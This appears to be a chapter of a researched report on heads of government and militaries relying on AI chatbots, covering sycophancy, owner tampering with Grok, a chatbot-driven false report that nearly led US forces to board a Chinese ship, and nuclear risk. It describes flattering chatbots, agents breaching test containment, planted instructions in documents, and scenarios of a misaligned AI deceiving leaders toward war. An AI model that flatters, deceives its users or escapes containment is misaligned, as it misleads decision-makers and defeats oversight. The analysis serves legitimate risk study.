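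The reported answer also didn't cover what would happen after the celebrations. Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government. In July 2026, when reporters asked Trump when Venezuela would hold elections, he said the country was "not really ready for them yet", according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump says Venezuela is 'not ready yet' for elections* (2026). Trump may have asked human advisers about the succession, but a chatbot asked only about the first few days will usually cover only those days.

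### The letter from Raskin and Garcia

On 28 October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). Their legal argument relies on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes the records of a presidency public property. The Act covers documents that the president or his staff create or receive in the course of activities that relate to his official duties. Because the president creates prompts and receives answers, Raskin and Garcia argue that the White House must keep both. They apply the same argument to his staff and to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

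They were also concerned that Trump had consulted an error-prone chatbot about a military operation but had not consulted Congress, and they cited the false AI report about a Chinese ship as an example of such errors. They warned that using unsecured chatbots could expose secrets, and feared that whoever designs a chatbot could use it to influence the president.

Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), they wanted to know how the president uses AI, what security safeguards exist, whether staff may enter classified information, how the White House stores the chats and whether outside companies can see them. AFP also reported that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

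A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law. No public report of a briefing appears to have followed. As members of the minority, Raskin and Garcia could ask for information but not issue a subpoena. Cortellessa (2026) pointed out in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* that both were in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House in the November elections.

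#### What the law requires

The White House's answer leaves much unresolved because the administration disputes the law itself. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates" (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*). A White House spokesperson promised that Trump would still run a "rigorous records retention program" (NOTUS, *Justice Department Says the Presidential Records Act Is Unconstitutional*), but under that opinion preserving records would be voluntary.

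Judge John Bates disagreed in May, finding the Act likely to be constitutional and ordering most White House staff to obey it. He also thought the White House's new records guidance probably fell short of the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). His order covers text messages, including Signal messages, but does not directly bind the president or vice president, because courts generally may not issue such orders against a president for official acts, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026) reports that appeal judges seemed deeply doubtful of the government's case at a hearing on 16 October.

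Even if the government loses, the December conversation may be hard to recover. If Musk opened Grok on his own phone, the only written copy could be on xAI's servers. A 2014 amendment to the Act requires officials to copy messages from private accounts to official ones within 20 days, but it covers messages between people and may not apply to a chatbot. Trump's questions about his legacy might also count as personal.

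In March 2025 the British government released some of the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, after New Scientist requested it under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The request succeeded because he had used the chatbot in his official capacity and his department had kept the text.

A transcript alone would not let investigators rerun a conversation to find out why a chatbot gave a particular answer. They would also need the same version of the model, any documents the user uploaded, and the system prompt, which contains the hidden instructions that a company attaches to every conversation.

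### How training for approval produces flattery

Sycophancy was a likely risk in the December conversation, because a user who asks an AI about his own legacy will often be pleased by a generous answer. There is no evidence that Grok's answer about Maduro was sycophantic, and an opponent of the raid might have received the same answer.

Sycophancy comes largely from the way companies train chatbots. The chatbot writes two replies to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher with that model. If people slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

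The preference need not be strong. Suppose that, when two replies are equally good, people choose the more agreeable one 55 per cent of the time. In the usual mathematical model, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.2/β), where β measures how strongly developers hold the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree about 88 per cent of the time afterwards. These invented numbers illustrate how training can turn a mild human preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

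Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that, in real training data, people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made the problem worse with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become excessively agreeable. The new model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard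 tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

A government could easily repeat this mistake. If it chose an AI adviser by asking officials which one they found most helpful, it would select for the trait it should avoid.

xAI has measured sycophancy in its own models. In the tests it published for Grok 4.1, the version it released in November 2025, the model gave sycophantic answers roughly 20 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent for Grok 4. Nobody has said which version Trump used.

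### How flattering advice affects judgement

Experiments suggest that agreement from a chatbot makes people more certain that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives, those who received flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again.

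A quarrel between friends is very different from a confrontation between nuclear powers. But in a standoff like the Cuban missile crisis, a leader on either side who became surer of being right and less willing to make the first concession would be dangerous.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. The researchers also separated the effects of the chatbot's praise from those of its facts. Praise made people enjoy the conversation, but one-sided facts changed their views. Telling a chatbot to leave out compliments would therefore not solve the problem.

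In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested whether agreement stops people from discovering that they are wrong. They asked 557 people to work out the hidden rule behind sets of numbers with an AI's help. People found the rule about five times as often when the AI drew its examples from all the sets that fitted the rule as when they used an ordinary chatbot, which tended to give examples that fitted their current guess. The ordinary chatbot hindered people about as much as one told to flatter them. All of the ordinary chatbot's examples could be true, just as the blood drives that the KGB's London station reported were real.

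In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), a political scientist and dean of Columbia University's school of international affairs, applies this concern to presidents. She warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". A leader could then count the same belief twice. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an enemy is about to attack, and mentions this fear while asking a chatbot for its assessment. If the chatbot repeats the fear, its answer contains no new information and the president's estimate should stay at 50 per cent. But if the president treats the answer as the finding of an independent analyst, whose warnings are twice as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not, the estimate rises to 67 per cent. That is above the 60 per cent at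 which the leader in the threshold model would strike.

Human staff do this too, as the KGB's London officers did for Moscow. But a president probably knows that an ambitious aide may be flattering him, and he may not suspect an AI of the same.

### When the owner can change the answers

A leader who relies on a company's chatbot also depends on the people who control it. The best-documented examples involve Grok, partly because so many people use it publicly on X, Musk's social network.

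On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. Musk had publicly made similar claims about South Africa, but nobody has shown that he was involved. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor its answers at all hours.

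By xAI's own account, one employee could change what Grok told millions of people about a political subject. Users noticed quickly because the change was clumsy. Far fewer people could notice a subtler instruction that applied only to questions about Taiwan, for example, or only to one customer's account. If it affected only a president's private chats, the president might be the only person able to notice.

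Raskin and Garcia blamed Musk's changes for the antisemitic posts Grok produced in July 2025, when it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained in more detail that an update had included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Grok then repeated extremist views from users' posts, so its owner's instructions had in effect made it more sycophantic.

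That same month, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's opinions before answering. Willison thought this was probably unintended, and that the model had inferred that its owner's views mattered. A chatbot can therefore lean towards its owner even if nobody tells it to. xAI later added an instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. In November 2025, about a month before the Oval Office meeting, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said that users had manipulated it with hostile prompts.

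None of this shows that anyone tampered with the answer about Maduro. Raskin and Garcia cite Musk's business in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, as a possible conflict of interest. But an owner trying to please Beijing would presumably have wanted Grok to discourage the raid, and the reported answer encouraged it.

Publishing system prompts helps only a little, because outsiders cannot easily confirm that a customer's chatbot uses the published prompt, and a company can slant a model through training. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, consults several independent models when an answer is hard to find. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, prefers them to come from different countries. But she also warns about espionage, and an American president could not safely ask a Chinese chatbot about plans for a war with China.

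### An adviser with no job to lose

Private AI advice has advantages for a leader. Presidents can dismiss almost everyone who briefs them, so their advisers have reason to hold back. Lyndon Johnson spoke more freely in October 1962 when Kennedy was out of the room. A chatbot has no career to protect. A president can ask it a basic question about missile ranges at any hour without embarrassing himself or starting a rumour that he is considering war. He can also ask it for the best argument against his plan.

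In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he did not enter sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT and warned that relying on it for simple things could lead to overconfidence.

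Two months later, Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". He was using AI to help build models for decisions that affected his organisation and its readiness. This mattered because his troops faced a nuclear-armed North Korea.

A chatbot doesn't fear dismissal, but it may still flatter a leader as much as a nervous aide would if its training taught it to win approval. A company that wants to keep a government contract also has reason not to annoy the president. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' research preferred agreeable chatbots when they had a choice, so a leader who tried several might well settle on the one that agreed most.

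A good human adviser also raises things the president did not ask about. Llewellyn Thompson told Kennedy directly that he disagreed. The next morning he could have come back with a new argument, called the secretary of state or resigned. A chatbot that answers only the question it is asked does none of this, and if the conversation is private, nobody else will notice what it left out. A president would benefit more, at less risk, by using the chatbot to prepare hard questions and then putting them to people who had seen the intelligence.

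### How a nuclear crisis would differ

| | Venezuela | A nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|
| What the leader asks about | The reaction of a population | The intentions of a few people and the location of their weapons |
| Public evidence | Plentiful | Scarce and possibly faked |
| Time to decide | Weeks | Minutes to days |
| Cost of a bad answer | A failed raid or unrest | Possibly millions of deaths |
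| When the leader learns whether it was right | Within days | Perhaps never |

Grok could answer the question about Maduro reasonably well from news reports. A public chatbot has no comparable evidence about whether a Russian submarine commander has received new orders, but it may still produce a fluent answer. A president who had found the chatbot ingenious on Venezuela might not notice that this answer was only a guess.

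A chatbot could affect a launch-on-warning decision only through earlier conversations, for instance if it had affirmed a president's suspicions about an enemy's character over months of discussion. In a crisis lasting several days, the president could consult it every night, and a sycophantic chatbot would agree with him as he grew more afraid.

The questions could also be dangerous if other governments read them. Anyone with access to Grok's records in December 2025 might have learned that Trump was thinking about capturing Maduro, and Venezuela could have used that information to hide him. If Russian or Chinese intelligence learned that an American president had asked how their country would respond to a limited nuclear strike, leaders there might mistake an idle question for a plan and put their forces on alert.

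## The false AI report about a Chinese ship, spring 2026

Nothing shows that Grok's answers changed American policy on Venezuela, but a few months later a chatbot's mistake led the American military to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a military analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of the ship, which was in the Middle East. The resulting intelligence report said the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the chatbot's mistake about the cargo just before the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

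### What CNN reported

CNN relied on four anonymous sources. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third source said military planes were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

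The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

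CNN received no response from the Pentagon or from Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that had supplied the information about the cargo. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying and did not say where it was going. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that nobody has established whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official said the government's tools were not necessarily very different from commercial ones. It is also unclear who approved the interception, whether the president knew about it, and whether anyone in Beijing noticed.

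Other outlets changed CNN's story within three days, although they could all read the original. Ynet credited all four sources with the details about the boarding party and the planes. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credited the analyst with discovering the error, whereas CNN had credited officials who examined the analyst's report. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, wrote that the United States had nearly "attacked" the ship. These changes are small, but an intelligence report can change similarly when it passes between offices, and its readers often can't look up the original.

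### How the doubt disappeared

The sources described what the analyst and the chatbot did, but nobody has published the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer or the report. Any account of exactly where the doubt disappeared is therefore partly a guess.

The trouble may have started with the question, because many goods on a cargo list have both ordinary and nuclear uses. Vacuum pumps, for example, are used in food factories and in uranium enrichment plants. If an analyst asks whether a pump could be part of a nuclear weapons programme, the correct answer is yes, but that is only weak evidence of what a particular pump is for. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies thought that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Energy Department correctly thought the tubes were for rockets. A similar specialist might have recognised the Chinese ship's cargo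 immediately.

The chatbot then merged several kinds of source. Suppose the cargo list shows pumps, someone on an intercepted call mentions a delivery for "the project", and, according to a website, the shipping company once carried machine parts to Iran. Ordinary trade could explain all three, but a fluent paragraph can make them look like a single story, and the reader can't tell which of them the conclusion depends on.

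The written report's format probably gave readers false reassurance. Since 2007 a directive has required American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from judgement. Readers who see a familiar layout may assume that the analyst has done this work, but an AI can copy the layout without anyone having done it.

An invented example shows how little each version needs to change.

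| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Cargo list | Vacuum pumps, 40 units |
| Chatbot's answer | The pumps are consistent with use in uranium enrichment |
| Intelligence report | The vessel is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme |
| Operational plan | Board the vessel and secure the nuclear components |

The first two lines could both be true. The report leaves out the words "consistent with", and the plan presents the claim as a fact about what the boarding party will find.

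The report probably became harder to question as it circulated. Lillis and Cohen write that it "immediately set off alarm bells" across the military. An officer who received it from two offices might have taken the second copy as confirmation, although both came from the same chatbot conversation. Few readers could easily have asked how sure the analyst was.

Once commanders began planning, their staff had other questions to settle, such as where to meet the ship and how many people to send. Someone who joined then might have seen aircraft taking off and assumed that the intelligence was solid. CIA officers had deliberately removed doubts about their suspect Soviet agents, but the doubts about the ship could have disappeared without anyone deciding to remove them.

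### What stopped the operation

Officials took a closer look at the report just before the operation, learned that AI had helped to produce it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The public accounts do not explain why they looked. American commanders may always review the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case the system worked, though very late, or they may have been lucky that one officer was curious.

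The officials caught the mistake because they could check the report against its source material. A reviewer who had only the AI's summary would have been much less likely to catch it, as in the experiments on automation bias. The officials also had time. A cargo ship sailing at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so a delay of an hour or two would rarely let it escape. A president deciding whether to launch on warning would have only minutes to make the same checks.

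*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. This is sensible, but the chatbot had already drawn on several sources. Cross-checking helps only if someone considers separately what each source shows.

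A note that the report was AI-generated might have prompted an earlier check. But such labels become less informative as AI becomes common, because eventually nearly every document will carry one. A note stating what the AI did would be more useful, because readers could then distinguish harmless help, such as correcting an analyst's spelling, from identifying the cargo, which was the whole substance of the report. The ship report could have read: "The manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps. A chatbot suggested a nuclear use. No specialist has checked this." A commander who read that would probably have called a specialist before sending any aircraft. The specialist could have found the mistake quickly if the report had included the analyst's question, the chatbot's full answer and the documents it used.

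### How widely the military and intelligence agencies use AI

American intelligence agencies were experimenting with generative AI about three years before the release of ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) describes an operation from that time in which a Silicon Valley firm analysed unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking. The results were far better than those of human analysts working alone.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" to make the military an "AI-first" force. A memo announcing the strategy promised to give the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem Post. By June, about half that number were using the department's GenAI.mil service. The strategy also covers decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying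 out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

Hegseth said the strategy would "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some barriers only waste time, but the phrase would also cover a rule that a second analyst must read the original cargo list. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China, but in the ship case the rush to use AI could itself have caused a clash with China.

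The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI. Schuler writes that they require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and their users to exercise appropriate judgement. But CNN found that organisations used different tools and safety procedures, and had no common standard for verifying AI output. A system can count as traceable because it logs every question, even if the report that reaches a commander includes nothing from that log.

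Even rare mistakes add up at this scale. If one in a thousand of GenAI.mil's 1.5 million users makes one AI-assisted intelligence claim a month, and 1 per cent of those claims contain a serious error that the user misses, there would be 15 false claims a month. The real figure could be much higher or lower. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

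#### AI in the war with Iran

The United States used AI from the first day of the war. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the president launched the air attack with the help of Anthropic's tools, within hours of declaring that the government would stop using them. According to Air Force Times, the Washington Post reported that software had generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, helping the United States hit more than 1,000 targets.

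One of the American strikes hit a school. CNN's sources on the preliminary findings said Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated intelligence that did not show the school. People looking into the strike wanted to know whether a human had verified the target, but had received no official explanation when Air Force Times reported on it. AI may not have caused this mistake, because outdated intelligence can mislead a human planner too.

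Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

About 21 people could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift if they spent ten minutes on each. But they would need to be able to read satellite photographs and have access to current intelligence. A commander who is short of such people may be tempted to use more AI, which then produces more targets for them to check.

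### How someone could plant a false report

Nobody has reported that anyone tampered with the information about the Chinese ship. On the available evidence, a chatbot made a mistake and an analyst failed to notice it. But someone who wanted American forces to board a Chinese ship could have tried to produce the same report deliberately.

An attacker would find it easiest to start with public information, for example by posting a false trade record or a website for an invented supplier to Iran's nuclear programme. If a chatbot found this material while answering the analyst's question, it might combine it with genuine intercepts. The report would then rest partly on secret intelligence and partly on a page anyone could have written, and its readers might assume it was all secret. A more skilled attacker could hide instructions in a document, since AI models sometimes follow commands in the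 text they read.

In August 2026, a month before CNN's story, the head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned that AI-made deception was weakening leaders' confidence in digital information. He was speaking at a conference in Honolulu, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. His own staff had played tricks on him with AI, and he said that people outside the inner circle probably couldn't have spotted the fakes. He expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to attack the data that American forces rely on. The Pentagon and other parts of the government were spending "a good bit of time and energy" on protecting that data.

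Bradley also praised AI for speeding up intelligence, citing the April rescue of an F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines, which had depended on closely coordinated intelligence. An intelligence official described a system that combined dozens or even thousands of data sources and updated every 15 minutes. The system gives commanders a far fuller picture than they used to have, but it also gives a forger many more places to insert something false, which might reach every user at the next update.

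Better protection of classified databases would leave the public sources exposed. A former State Department official told Defense One that the government had closed or weakened several offices that watched for foreign influence. The official said analysts elsewhere might also keep quiet about what they saw, because the subject was no longer good for their careers.

Successful deception can also make people doubt genuine information. If American officers had boarded three ships because of forged reports, they might ignore a true report about a fourth. An enemy who wanted to move nuclear components by sea might plant several false alarms first.

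#### Khawaja Asif's warning to Israel

A fabricated story can reach a senior official without any AI. In December 2016 the website AWD News published a false story that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan sent ground troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that "Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". The Israeli defence ministry replied that the report was entirely false.

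The story wrongly attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left office seven months earlier. Any official who followed Israeli politics could have noticed the mistake, but Asif apparently replied before anyone checked. He could not have telephoned the Israeli ambassador, because Pakistan had no diplomatic relations with Israel.

As defence minister, Asif belonged to the committee that decides on Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. But his warning was a tweet, not an order, and neither country is known to have moved any forces. He may have believed the story or seen a chance to sound tough at home. Either way, a forged article led a minister of one nuclear-armed state to issue a public nuclear warning to another.

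The forgers of 2016 wrote a clumsy headline and named the wrong man. A current AI model would probably avoid both mistakes and could produce supporting articles in Hebrew, Urdu and English within minutes. An assistant summarising the news for a minister might then find five articles that agreed with one another.

### Whether it "almost started a war"

The claim comes from one anonymous source. CNN itself wrote more cautiously that any American operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes much further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive wrote that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

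Past confrontations support the milder prediction. In 1993 American officials wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. The American government refused to apologise. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav military office, and killed three Chinese citizens. China protested furiously and suspended military contacts, but did not retaliate with force.

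These cases are only partly reassuring. China was much weaker in the 1990s and now has a naval base in Djibouti, close to the Middle East. In spring 2026, American forces were also fighting a war in the region, so both sides might have been quicker to shoot. International law sometimes lets a country at war search neutral merchant ships for military supplies. Washington could have used this to justify the boarding, though Beijing might well have rejected the argument.

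Several more things would have had to go wrong for the boarding to cause a war. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the step above it has happened.

| After American forces board the ship | Lower guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies | 10% | 30% |
| China responds with force | 10% | 30% |
| The fighting grows into a war | 20% | 50% |
| All three happen | 0.2% | 4.5% |

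Even with the higher guesses, the chance of war is below one in twenty, so "almost started a war" seems too strong. "Almost boarded a Chinese ship by mistake" is fair if CNN's sources are right. The incident was also not a nuclear crisis, since there is no sign that leaders in either country thought nuclear weapons might be used.

Boarding the ship might not have ended the confusion. Sailors who found 40 vacuum pumps on a ship reported to be carrying nuclear components might have mistaken the pumps for those components. They could have seized the cargo and held the crew while experts in the United States studied photographs, and each day would have made it harder for either government to back down.

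The Yinhe affair suggests a slower way to handle such a report. Chinese and Saudi inspectors searched that ship together, with help from American experts, so nobody had to board it by force. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the Global Times that China and the United States should set up ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, and that they could do so without sharing their military models. A request from Washington for an inspection in 2026 might have warned a real smuggler, but it would also have given Beijing a chance to explain the cargo before any aircraft took off.

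Even a small risk of war from a single mistake grows if the mistake is repeated. If American forces boarded ten Chinese ships because of false reports, the chance of at least one war would be about 2 per cent on the lower guesses, compared with 0.2 per cent for one boarding, and about 37 per cent on the higher guesses.

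## An AI adviser with aims of its own

The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo had no known reason to send American forces on board, but a misaligned AI might have one. If its aims depended on what leaders believed about an enemy, it could further those aims by producing a false report, or a true but slanted one.

An AI can have an aim without feeling desire, as long as it keeps choosing whatever brings a certain result closer, even when circumstances change. For example, a model might overstate threats because alarming reports earned better ratings during its training. If it kept doing so after officials began to prefer calm reports, that would be a bad habit, but if it switched to false reassurance to keep their approval, it would be pursuing an aim.

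The argument that such a system could sway a nuclear decision has five premises:

1. The AI has an aim of its own that lasts long enough to matter.
2. Leaders, or the people who brief them, trust what it writes.
3. It can predict how they will react.
4. Nobody detects what it is doing in time.
5. A nuclear crisis serves its aim.

If all five are true, the AI could steer leaders towards using nuclear weapons without having access to them. An AI whose aim depended on peace could steer leaders away from using them in the same way.

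### From a hacked adviser to a disloyal one

RAND held three workshops in 2017 at which nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) describe a case from these workshops in which an AI serves as a "trusted adviser" on escalation but has no connection to the launchers. They expected that once an AI could beat people at military wargames, commanders would treat its suggestions as at least as good as those of human advisers, perhaps without good reason.

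This adviser had no aims of its own. Workshop participants worried mainly that an enemy would subvert it by hacking it, corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs. An enemy might, for instance, move its forces in a pattern that the AI had learned to classify as harmless. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because experts disagreed about whether it was plausible, and because it would "either save or destroy humanity" anyway.

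RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines hostile AI directly. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study considered two kinds of disinformation that an AI might use on nuclear decision-makers. "Soft" disinformation means messages about adversaries and political systems that make a strike seem necessary, while "hard" disinformation means manipulated technical data or signals. These correspond roughly to the slanted estimate and the false radar track.

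A study proposed by Michael Vermeer found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. This finding offers little reassurance about nuclear crises, because a war could kill a billion people without causing extinction. Vermeer's team also examined only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

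*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI with a motive to manipulate leaders. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned American AI wins the trust of officials, and fear of China helps to justify giving AI a larger role in industry and the armed forces. American and Chinese AIs then help to arrange a peace deal that secretly serves their own aims. They kill humanity with biological weapons only after they no longer need people. The scenario is a detailed guess, not evidence that any of this will happen. But its misaligned AI benefits from an arms race and then from peace, and a nuclear war would have ruined its plans.

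Strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately sets off or worsens a conflict between two nuclear-armed states. In this literature, the third party is usually a smaller state, an ally or a terrorist group. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) suggests the third party could be an AI that pays for its own computing power and so doesn't depend on any one laboratory. A month later, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) criticised other international relations scholars for concentrating on narrow military systems. They think an AI race could put a rival ahead or lead to war, and could also leave AI beyond anyone's control.

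### Evidence of unintended aims

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) summarises the usual theoretical argument that developers may by default create highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human values, even if nobody designs them to be warlike. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so such systems may learn to seek them. An AI whose only goal was to keep running a particular calculation would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

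There is some evidence that current models behave in ways nobody intended. Panda cites AI agents that breached their containment during tests in the summer of 2026, and says that agents can act in surprising and undesirable ways while pursuing their goals. He leaves open whether the breaches were signs of misalignment. Vermeer notes in Scientific American that developers have also observed a capacity for scheming and deception in AI.

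An agent that breaks out of a test may only be trying to finish its task. The breakout does not show that the agent has an aim that lasts from one task to the next, let alone for years, or any preference about wars or governments. Developers train models hard to complete tasks, and that alone could lead models to deceive and to exceed their permissions.

An AI adviser's aim could last without continuous memory. Every copy of a model has the same internal settings, so if training had left a slight preference for keeping the model in service, each copy could act on it whenever a report offered the chance, without communicating with other copies or remembering a plan. Researchers have not found a preference of this kind that bears on nuclear weapons, but they cannot yet inspect a model thoroughly enough to rule one out.

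### Trust, prediction and detection

The easiest premise to accept is that people will trust the AI, at least the staff who prepare briefings. Calabria (2026) writes in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that RAND's prediction of an AI adviser by 2040 has already largely come true. This seems too strong, because his examples are uses of AI in nuclear command systems to improve information flows, situational awareness and cybersecurity, and none of these amounts to advice on whether to escalate. They do, however, put AI output in front of the people who give that advice. Many of the officers in the experiments on military AI were reluctant to rely on it, and some of RAND's workshop participants were sure that people would never let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war. Other participants could imagine growing comfortable with it, and the split seemed to follow age.

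A government might also trust an AI that it never chose to use. In one of Panda's examples, an AI poses online as a human expert on a country's missiles. Journalists cite its accurate posts, and a rival country's intelligence agency starts following them. During a crisis, the AI publishes fabricated but consistent evidence that the first country has moved warheads to a forward base, and the agency believes it because the source has never been wrong. The KGB's controlled agents won the CIA's trust in much the same way. Panda admits that the plan might fail if the agency's own AI tools were as capable as the impostor.

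Predicting how a reader will react is harder than gaining their trust. In the persuasion experiments, a model learned to predict which replies would change people's minds, but it had tens of thousands of conversations to learn from. There is no such record for presidents in nuclear crises. The AI would also have to know whether an exaggerated report on enemy missiles would make a president wait or strike, and how the enemy's leaders would then react. The KGB could not know whether its own exaggerations would lead to waiting or striking.

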